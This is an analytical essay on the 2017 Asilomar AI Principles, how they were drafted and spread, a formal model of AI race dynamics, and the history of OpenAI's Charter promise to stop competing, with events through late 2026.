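The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drew up the principles. They collected views on how to manage AI from existing reports on its benefits and dangers, and condensed these into draft principles by looking for overlaps. They then surveyed the participants and revised the draft heavily before the conference. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft and proposed new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, competing versions of the same principle. FLI then asked all the participants which versions they supported, and kept only principles that at least 90% of them backed.

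With 157 people voting, sixteen could have kept any principle off the list, and DeepMind, Google and OpenAI together had more than sixteen people there. The high threshold that makes the final text look impressive also let small groups block principles that would have inconvenienced them. FLI's account doesn't name the rejected principles, which would be the best evidence of what developers were unwilling to promise.

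Scott Alexander, the blogger whose warning about openness had reached OpenAI's founders a year earlier, attended the conference. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, he dismisses most of the draft principles as "generic platitudes". Some participants rolled their eyes at the exercise, while others became so invested that they nearly came to blows at their tables.

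Alexander was more impressed by what the meeting did for the reputation of safety research. One speaker described a young researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject from his professor, and later found out that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. At Asilomar, people like these could watch famous colleagues applaud a call to break the taboo. Alexander thought the conference convinced everybody that everybody agreed on the value of alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was joking, but a public vote can help create the agreement it is supposed to measure, because people who believe their colleagues hold an expectation may start to act on it.

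### What the text contains

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three parts. The first five principles, on research, call for AI that benefits people, funding to study how to achieve this, good relations between researchers and policymakers, a culture of trust, and cooperation to prevent a race in which developers cut corners on safety.

Of the next thirteen principles, headed "Ethics and Values", some deal with matters that already affected people in 2017, such as privacy and the use of AI in court. Others call for humans to stay in control of what they delegate to machines, for everyone to share in the wealth AI creates, and for states to avoid an arms race in autonomous weapons.

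The last five principles, "Longer-term Issues", come closest to the concerns of MIRI and FHI. One calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves, a danger I. J. Good and Yudkowsky had described. Another, on superintelligence, is almost word for word the "common good principle" that Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book. These concerns had gained acceptance since 2009, when Horvitz and Selman's AAAI panel suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely. Both men were on the committee that organised the 2017 conference. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that MIRI staff and several leading AI researchers had signed the Principles.

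Two of the principles are close to MIRI and FHI's norm of learning to control a superhuman AI *before* building it. The value alignment principle requires that highly autonomous systems have goals that "can be assured to align with human values", and the principle on self-improving systems requires "strict safety and control measures". But neither explicitly requires a lab to work out the controls before it starts building, so a lab could work them out along the way and still claim to follow both.

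### How the wording won agreement

Most of the principles are in the passive voice or have a machine as their subject, so they describe a desirable outcome without naming anyone who must bring it about. For example, an arms race in autonomous weapons "should be avoided", but the text doesn't specify who should avoid it or how. Only the "Race Avoidance" principle gives developers an action to take, which is to "actively cooperate". Under another principle, designers and builders have a responsibility for the moral implications of AI, but no particular task.

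Three of the principles use the word "must", and two of these are in the longer-term group. The firmest language therefore applies mostly to systems that nobody had built yet, and a developer could accept it in 2017 without changing anything.

The principle on research funding shows how vagueness made agreement easier. Under it, investment in AI should be "accompanied by funding for research on ensuring its beneficial use". A company that spent a billion dollars on AI and a thousand dollars on safety would satisfy this. If the principle had named a share, such as a tenth, outsiders could have checked each lab's budget against it, and the labs would have had a reason to vote no.

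Another principle would have been very demanding if taken literally: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Nobody could do this reliably for a large neural network in 2017, and Alexander reports that the opacity of such systems kept coming up at the conference. Google and Facebook were already using neural networks in products with hundreds of millions of users. AI leaders at both companies endorsed the Principles, but neither company withdrew its networks, so they must have regarded the principle as a hope for the future rather than a condition for releasing a product.

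The principle on risks is a clever compromise. Under it, catastrophic and existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected ...". Expected impact is the probability of a danger multiplied by the harm it would do. About 7.5 billion people were alive in 2017. A signatory who thought AI had a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody would put the expected impact at 750 million deaths and would call for an enormous effort. A signatory who put the chance at one in a billion would expect seven or eight deaths, and might think the problem deserved about as much effort as a dangerous road junction. Both would be following the principle, because it doesn't specify the probability, which MIRI and its critics had been arguing about for a decade.

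Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the Principles even though the one called "Capability Caution" bothered him. It advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there is no consensus about them. Weld told FLI that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, "so of course I agree". But he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was an imminent danger, and that this implication distracted from bigger and nearer problems. He was much more worried about people losing their jobs, and about terrorists using AI to kill, than about a machine that decided to kill on its own.

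Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, signed on to the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He compared AI safety to cryptography, where designers assume the worst case, and concluded that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. The principle he and Weld agreed on would not have helped them settle a lab's budget.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, offered one explanation for the vagueness. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him calling the meeting "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". Doctors and engineers have professional bodies, licences and a long record of accidents to learn from. The Asilomar attendees included economists, lawyers, philosophers and a UN weapons inspector, and they were writing about machines that mostly didn't exist.

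The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could also reply that it never meant the Principles as rules. Its *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes them as material for "vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals". Broad agreement can be a sensible first step if someone later fills in the details, but until then it is hard to accuse a developer of breaking the Principles.

### The first Asilomar conference

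Holding the 2017 meeting at Asilomar invited comparison with an earlier meeting there that had produced real rules. In 1972 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed joining genetic material from a monkey virus to a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium found in the human gut. Scientists and members of the public worried about what might happen if an artificial organism escaped. Blue and Hogan (2024) recount in *Getting democracy wrong* that a committee chaired by Berg published a letter in 1974 asking researchers to suspend work on recombinant DNA, as this technique is called, until they understood its hazards better. Researchers did so, in the first voluntary moratorium in the history of molecular biology.

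In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar for four days to decide how recombinant DNA research could safely resume. They settled on containment, which meant putting physical and biological barriers between the new organisms and the outside world. The following year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, made containment a condition of its funding.

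| | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | AI, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 140, nearly all scientists | About 157 researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers |
| Sacrifice beforehand | Researchers suspended their experiments | None |
| Result | Conditions for resuming particular kinds of experiment | 23 general principles |
| Enforcement | The NIH made the rules a condition of its grants | None |

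The biologists' rules were specific enough to be wrong. Sydney Brenner, who had helped write the summary of the 1975 conference, later mocked the NIH's version in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Alexander's post. The rules required stricter containment for DNA from more dangerous organisms, even if the experimenter used only a fragment of it. By that logic, Brenner wrote, DNA from a lion would need more careful handling than DNA from a domestic cat. The AI principles aren't open to this kind of criticism because they don't require anyone to handle anything in a particular way.

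The norm of caution about recombinant DNA reached the top of the four-level scale because researchers followed it before any agency made them, even though it set back their own work. Two differences from AI help explain this. The biologists could name the experiments that worried them, whereas the fears at Asilomar in 2017 concerned systems that might be decades away. Many of the biologists also depended on public grants, so a government agency could enforce the rules by withholding money. DeepMind was funded by Google and OpenAI by rich donors, so no agency could have withheld their funding.

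The 1975 case partly supports both the frontier view and the outsider view. Berg wanted to do the experiments himself, so the norm had the support of a worried builder from early on. But he was an ordinary researcher who changed his plans after others raised concerns, not someone who had entered the field to make it safer. The outsiders in AI hoped the same would happen at Google or Facebook.

Some of the biologists doubted that anyone could repeat their success. Organisers of the original conferences met at Asilomar again in 2000 with ethicists, lawyers and historians, and concluded that the model no longer suited even biology, partly because commercial interests had become powerful. Berg warned in 2008 that once company scientists dominate a field, it is too late for scientists to govern themselves this way. By 2017 company scientists already dominated the part of AI that FLI cared about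 most. A consensus also does little to restrain people who never joined it. In 2015 biologists held a meeting in the style of Asilomar on editing human embryos, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited some.

### Who was entitled to write the rules?

Blue and Hogan criticise the 1975 and 2017 meetings as undemocratic. They argue that in 1975 scientists turned a public question into a technical one by limiting the discussion to laboratory safety. This kept the participants in control of their own research and left out the questions of what society wanted genetic engineering for and who would profit from it. The public could only react to what the experts had decided.

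Blue and Hogan think the 2017 meeting was worse. Many of its participants stood to make money from AI, and Blue and Hogan accuse FLI of using the meeting to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a leading moral priority. They think this harmfully diverts attention from problems such as racist software, surveillance and the power of large companies. They also find the principles carelessly written. The privacy principle, for instance, covers data people generate themselves but not data others collect about them.

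*Getting democracy wrong* contains some factual errors. Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number on FLI's list. They name Meredith Whittaker among the critics who were conspicuously absent, but she is in the group photograph. They also regret the absence of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which did not exist until 2021. They exaggerate when they complain that the conference was about doomsday. The conference spent one afternoon on superintelligence, one morning on the prospects for human-level AI, and the rest of its time on economics, law and ethics. The American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch both had speakers there.

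The main criticism is harder to answer because the Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the guests, and only they could vote. FLI invited public comment through a web page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, after the list was final.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defends invitation-only meetings of experts on the grounds that the people developing AI have "a huge responsibility and opportunity to shape it for the best". Its *Asilomar AI Principles*, a short statement on its conference work, argues that such meetings improve "common understanding". CSER (2017), the Cambridge institute whose founders all spoke at the conference, praised the "strong leadership from the AI community". The practical case is that Hassabis and LeCun were more likely to sign something they had helped to write than the conclusions of a citizens' assembly.

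Involving the people who built AI allowed them to remove whatever they disliked. Members of the public, with no research programme or share price to protect, might have written a text that specified who must do what, but they would have had no more power than FLI to make a lab obey it. The biologists of 1975 consulted the public no more than FLI did, and their rules still had force, so the lack of public consultation doesn't explain why the AI principles were weak. Blue and Hogan also argue that the Principles strengthened industry's control over AI policy, but they name no law that the Principles displaced.

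### California's two resolutions

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to CSER. The total eventually reached 5,720, of whom 1,797 were AI or robotics researchers. FLI's website let any visitor add a name, so the other 3,923, more than two-thirds of the total, could have been anyone.

Politicians made the endorsement sound more impressive than FLI did. FLI's page describes the signatories outside AI research as "others". A 2023 California resolution calls them "leaders in government, industry, and academia", and the official analysis of that resolution describes the 1,797 researchers who signed as almost 1,800 of the world's leading AI researchers.

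California's legislature took up the Principles twice. Kevin Kiley, a Republican in the Assembly, the lower house, introduced the first resolution, ACR 215, in April 2018. He told Techwire, a news service covering government technology in California, that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". In support of the Principles, he pointed out that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them. The Assembly passed the resolution in June, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018). The Senate passed it on 30 August by 39 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018).

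In *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the Future of Life Institute called the state's endorsement "a historic step" but conceded that the Principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Kiley's argument shows that company researchers' signatures made it easy for politicians to endorse the same text, much as states in Finnemore and Sikkink's model adopt a norm because respected states already have.

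The second resolution, ACR 96, came in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a national subject, and was nearly identical to the first. It had two operative sentences. In one, the legislature "expresses its support" for the Principles, and in the other it tells the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of the resolution to the member who proposed it. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Assembly passed it in August by 74 votes to none. Nine days later the Senate sent it to a committee, where it died.

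The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *ACR 96* (2023), records no organisation as supporting or opposing the resolution, which shows how little was at stake. Technology companies, which employ many lobbyists in Sacramento, had evidently seen nothing in it to oppose. The analysis also lists other AI proposals from that session that would have required the state to spend money or take on new duties. Two of them, one to create a state office for AI and one to regulate software that makes decisions about people, had already stalled in the committees that examine the cost of legislation.

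The analysis also mistakenly says that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" that AI leaders had warned of in a public statement that May. The resolution reprints all 23 principles, including the one on "catastrophic or existential risks", which the analysis itself reprints a page earlier.

### Did the long-term principles spread?

Lists of AI principles multiplied after 2017. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) surveyed ethics guidelines from around the world and found 84 documents, 88% of them issued after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The Asilomar Principles came near the start of this wave, and Blue and Hogan credit them with setting the agenda for what followed. The timing fits, but many of the concerns in these guidelines, such as privacy, bias and accountability, were already in the news, and other bodies would probably have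 written guidelines without FLI.

The five longer-term principles are a better sign of influence, because few organisations would have thought of them independently. Jobin and her colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents into eleven broad principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, fairness in 68, and the avoidance of harm and responsibility in 60 each. Existential risk is not among the eleven. Some documents may still have mentioned it, since a sentence about human extinction would probably have been counted under the avoidance of harm, along with ordinary security and safety. But if many of them had discussed superintelligence at length, it would probably have had its own heading.

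Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 of the best-known guidelines and stated that none of them discusses existential threats or a malevolent AGI. The Asilomar Principles, one of the 21, contradict this. He ignored passing mentions except in guidelines so short that they contained nothing else, but that exception should have covered the Asilomar text, which is 646 words long by his own count. Two more guidelines on his list also contradict him. OpenAI's Charter is entirely about AGI, and the Beijing AI Principles, backed by China's science ministry, call for continuing research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

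The Beijing text is the most interesting of these for the outsiders, because a body that was not a safety-motivated lab put the long-term concern in writing. Alexander had noticed that the Asilomar participants were mostly American and European and had few contacts among Chinese researchers. CSER's *AI & Society Symposium* describes a follow-up that CSER helped hold in Tokyo, where more than half of about 100 participants came from Japan and nearby countries. Such meetings may or may not have had any influence in Beijing.

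Hagendorff's claim does hold for the lists that Google, Microsoft and IBM published. Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, signed the Asilomar Principles in 2017. Google published its principles in June 2018, and they cover safety, privacy and unfair bias but not superintelligence or existential risk. Facebook's head of AI had also signed, but Hagendorff notes that Facebook had published no systematic guidelines by 2019. DeepMind's short list, which it wrote for a unit studying AI's effects on society, also left out existential risk.

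Senior researchers at Google and Facebook publicly endorsed the long-term norm, but it went no further there. OpenAI, whose founders said they feared AGI, was the only leading lab to write the norm into a founding document. This is roughly what the frontier view predicts, although an indifferent company might also have left out a danger it considered remote simply because customers and journalists weren't asking about it.

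### Do written codes change what developers do?

Engineers may ignore a set of principles even after their company adopts it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested this experimentally using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States to imagine that they had just joined a company as a lead developer.

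The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. They told one group only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other group that the culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read eleven short dilemmas, most based on real questions from an online forum for programmers, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

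In one dilemma, the developer could copy the company's code onto a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. 84% of professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose to stay late, as did 84% of those who had not. McNamara and his colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any of the eleven dilemmas, for students or professionals.

Hagendorff cites this as showing that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero", but the experiment can't support so strong a claim. McNamara and his colleagues warn that their sample was too small to detect every effect. In another dilemma, about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, against 50% of those who didn't. With eleven dilemmas to compare, a gap like that can arise by chance, so the researchers were right not to count it as an effect,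 but it could also be real. They also note that several earlier experiments in other professions found fewer unethical choices among people who could consult a code.

The control group had also been told that the company valued ethical standards, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics, which may already have most of the effect a code can have. And the participants were answering a questionnaire about an imaginary employer, so nobody would think less of them for a bad answer. Norms work largely through the disapproval of colleagues, which was absent from the experiment.

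One incidental result was more encouraging. A dilemma about software that cheats in an official test closely resembled the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pass emissions inspections. None of the nineteen students who mentioned that scandal afterwards had been willing to write the cheating software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. Those who mentioned it may have cared more about ethics to begin with, but a well-known disaster may also influence engineers more than a list of principles does, and in 2017 there had been no such disaster involving AGI.

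The experiment is only indirect evidence about Asilomar. The ACM code made no detectable difference to professionals' answers even though it gives them individual duties, whereas the Asilomar Principles give individuals almost none. FLI was instead counting on the heads of labs to feel some pressure to live up to their public statements.

### Did any lab act on them?

The clearest evidence that this mechanism worked would be a lab that delayed a product, dropped a project or spent more on safety, citing the Principles as a reason. FLI would have had a strong incentive to publicise such a case, but neither its 2018 announcement nor its later statement on its conferences mentions one. The announcement lists famous signatories and the vote in California, and the later statement credits the Principles with influencing other "AI ethics and governance efforts". Blue and Hogan, who wanted to show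 that the Principles were harmful, don't cite a lab's decision either. Hagendorff cites Google's withdrawal from a military project, but attributes it to protests by employees. The Principles may still have influenced a lab privately, and a conversation at Asilomar could have mattered more than the text.

FLI itself was dissatisfied with the results. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. As Blue and Hogan recount, the letter quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that this level of planning was still missing. The Principles let FLI hold the labs to a standard that their own research leaders had endorsed, but none of the leading labs announced a pause.

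## Did the call to avoid a race have any effect?

Most of the Asilomar Principles required very little of developers, but following the one on "Race Avoidance" could have put them at a serious disadvantage. Under that principle, teams building AI should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. A lab that takes this seriously has to accept that a less careful rival may finish first. More than three years before the conference, FHI researchers had used a simple mathematical model to show why this is so hard.

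### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

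A team gets 1 point if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it minds another team winning. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with enmity 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with enmity 1 know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can overtake it by choosing anything below 0.3. At 0.29, the follower would have a 29% chance of success, which is better than getting nothing if the leader wins. The leader would then have to reduce its safety level to get back in front. This continues until the leader reaches 0.2, when the follower would need a safety level below 0 to overtake it. The leader then wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

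The general rule follows from comparing the follower's two options. Call the leader's safety *s* and its lead Δ. The follower expects *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, and slightly less than *s* − Δ if it overtakes. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can afford a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

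| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. If enmity is 1 and capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

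| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is likely to have a rival close behind and a team that will probably lose anyway risks less by being careless. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than haste. In that case only weak teams are careless, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

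Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that a race can become more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position may win without taking risks, so it has a reason to be careful. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. They thought AI teams in 2013 knew almost nothing about their positions, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Labs now learn a good deal about one another from their releases. For example, OpenAI reported large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

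### What the model leaves out

The percentages should not be read as forecasts, because several of the model's assumptions are weak. One is that only a single team can win. If Hanson was right about how innovations spread, a team could come second and still do well, so it would have less reason to take risks.

The model also assumes that each additional unit of safety slows development by the same amount. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, suggested that developers have some incentive to be safe because their systems must work in the real world. The commercial success of training on human preferences shows that this has sometimes been true.

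Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Its teams all agree on how dangerous a given shortcut is, but real developers disagree enormously. A lab that thinks disaster is very unlikely will cut precautions even if it has nothing against its rivals. The model also leaves out negotiation between teams and government restraint, although the same LessWrong discussion considered adding a regulator.

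Every team in the model has the same enmity, so the model can't show whether an unusually careful lab should join a race. It supports the outsiders' worry about new competitors only if the newcomer behaves like the other teams.

### What a promise can change

In the model, each team chooses whatever gives it the highest expected score. A public statement against racing doesn't by itself change those scores, so it doesn't change the choice. It can help only if it makes the teams less hostile or lets them make promises that other teams believe. To reduce hostility, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. They also suggest that teams make agreements to be safer than competition would allow.

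An agreement could benefit both sides a lot. Suppose two teams have enmity 1, capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows its own capability. Without an agreement, both teams in the model choose a safety level of 0.5, and each has a 25% chance of winning and succeeding. If both promise complete safety and keep the promise, each has a 50% chance.

But a team that secretly cut its safety to 0.8 would win the race 68% of the time and succeed in 80% of those wins, giving it a 54% chance of success overall. The honest team's chance would fall to 32%. Both teams therefore want the agreement but are tempted to break it unless somebody can check compliance.

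The Race Avoidance principle didn't specify any safety standard, so an outsider could not show that a lab had cut corners. There is also little sign that bringing rivals together at the conference reduced enmity between them. Musk attended, and a year later he was still measuring OpenAI against Google.

No leading lab has publicly cited the principle as its reason for slowing down. OpenAI's Charter, published fifteen months after the conference, is the closest thing to a successor. Both use the phrase "actively cooperate" and address the danger of a race. This may be a coincidence, since Brockman's email to Musk in January 2018 shows that OpenAI's founders were considering the problem for their own reasons, including the lab's reputation.

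### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter contains the only written promise from these years by a leading lab to give up a race. OpenAI worries that the late stages of AGI development could become a race that leaves too little time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

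This was a partial retreat from Altman's reasoning in 2015 that someone other than Google should get there first. It was also the kind of promise that can make the leader safer in the model. In the earlier example of two teams with enmity 1 and a lead of 0.2, if the follower drops out, the leader no longer has to hurry, and its safety can rise from 0.2 to 1. But the leader will keep hurrying unless it believes the promise.

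One lab's promise also has less effect when there are other competitors. If a third team is 0.3 behind the leader and stays in the race, the second team's withdrawal raises the leader's safety only from 0.2 to 0.3.

OpenAI's Charter doesn't name a judge to decide whether its clause applies, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to find that a competitor was careful, shared its values and was ahead. Each judgement leaves room for an excuse. OpenAI could say that the rival's values were wrong, or that its own chance of building AGI within two years was just as good. It would also need to know a great deal about the rival's unpublished work, and the rival would have to accept the help.

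Anthropic is an obvious candidate because it is a safety-motivated lab. But it has competed with OpenAI for years, and Landymore (2026) calls Amodei Altman's "arch nemesis" in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Altman would find it difficult to judge Amodei's values impartially, and Amodei would probably have the same difficulty with Altman's.

The Charter's next section also gives OpenAI a reason to stay in the race. It argues that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because advocacy alone would not be enough, a position close to the frontier view. A lab that believes this can still step aside at the very end, but staying at the frontier requires years of spending and hiring that make stepping aside harder.

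### Does the promise still stand?

OpenAI used to present the clause as a safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. Another was a cap on investors' returns, meant to remove the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit. In the model's terms, the cap was the stronger measure because it reduced what investors could gain from winning.

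The clause became an issue in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its nonprofit's control of the business. Several former employees tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that the restructured company could "no longer credibly commit" to the clause because shareholders would want it to race ahead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The court rejected the brief on the grounds that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before the court, according to the order quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*.

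In May 2025, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quoted the Charter's line about the cutting edge to California's attorney general, who was reviewing the restructuring. OpenAI argued that without more capital it would be overtaken by for-profit rivals that had no charitable mission, and it cited the huge sums that Google, Meta and xAI were raising or spending. OpenAI is unlikely to decide that a rival it describes this way deserves its help.

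The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead that October but demanded concessions. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint the new company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. California's attorney general also required the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission (California Attorney General, 2025). A Delaware official called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

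Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. It added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. The wording of the California agreement is another weakness, since it requires OpenAI to publish the Charter but doesn't explicitly require the company to keep each promise in it.

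Meanwhile, OpenAI dropped measures that had limited the rewards of winning. Its restructuring ended the arrangement under which all profits above the investors' caps went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit instead received 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this gives even the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had also included a clause that would end Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), a software developer who traced the clause's history, found that it appeared to end in April 2026.

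On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new list of principles. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when the company must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't mention stopping competition or helping a rival to finish first. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That overstates the change, because the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June with that promise intact.

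There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause, even as its leaders came to think AGI was very near. Curi and colleagues report that these leaders spoke openly of its arrival in September 2026. That same week, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic rather than contribute to what he saw as a race with OpenAI, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly".

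If AGI was that close for both companies, they were in the situation the clause's drafters feared. But the clause was written for a case where one project is clearly ahead, and it gives no guidance for a close race, the most dangerous kind in the model.

### Was it too early?

The norm against cutting corners may have been premature rather than ineffective. Labs had little to race for in 2017, because none was earning much from general-purpose AI and nobody knew how to build AGI. There were also few established precautions to skip, so the norm could hardly have changed anyone's conduct at the time. Norms can also take a long time to spread, as women's suffrage did.

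Developers had already competed for researchers in 2015, when OpenAI and DeepMind bid against each other to hire them. OpenAI's later treatment of its clause on stepping aside also suggests that an early promise doesn't necessarily grow stronger. The company made the promise when it had little to lose by stepping aside, and gave it less prominence once it had more to lose.

In the model, an early date could even have been an advantage. Before anybody knows who is ahead, each team can expect to gain from a binding agreement, as in the example where both teams' chances doubled. Once a team with enmity 1 knows that it is behind, it has nothing to gain from an agreement that lets the leader win safely. The years around 2017 were therefore a good time to ask for an enforceable promise, but it would have been hard to write one because nobody could say which precautions an AGI project would need.

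By late 2026 the heads of the leading labs were themselves arguing against racing. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly. In November he announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Landymore reports that it would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Yet OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which set out the proposal, defends commercial competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power.

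Asilomar probably deserves little credit for this. Amodei attended the conference and had been thinking about AI risk for years, but the first reason he gives for changing his mind is how fast AI had advanced since the summer. His delay was also only one company's decision, and its rivals were free to exploit it.

The labs now mostly ask others to impose restraint on everyone. Curi and colleagues describe executives urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to do this because the executives don't think their labs can safely slow down alone. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied in effect that the country had the same problem: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubted the companies' sincerity because technology firms have often called for one thing in public while paying lobbyists to seek the opposite.

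In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) accepts that the lead over China limits how long America can slow down by itself, but he reaches a different conclusion than Bessent. He thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the lead, so he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei, in the essay Lifland was answering, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

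## Which outside norms changed what labs did, and through what pressure?

No lab has given up a race, but some have changed their conduct in response to smaller requests. OpenAI held back a language model for nine months, a leading conference required researchers to write about the potential harms of their work, and Google let a military contract lapse. Different people applied the pressure in each case, and none of the changes lasted in its original form.

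### The Malicious Use report

In February 2017 researchers from FHI and CSER brought specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism to Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. Three of its 26 authors worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark, listed third, and Dario Amodei, listed last. The paper was mainly outsiders' work, since its authors are listed in order of contribution and the first two were Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER.

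The report left out the dangers FHI was known for studying. It covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and excluded accidents and races between developers. Readers could therefore share its concern about criminals using better software even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

Brundage and colleagues argued that much of the danger came from the habit of publishing everything. Other people could often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. Computer security offered a different model, in which a researcher who finds a flaw gives the software's maker time to fix it before making it public. They asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold their findings too, but didn't propose a rule. One option they listed was "central access", in which customers use a system on its owner's computers and never get a copy. They also warned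 that companies might cite the risk of misuse to justify secrecy that served their commercial interests.

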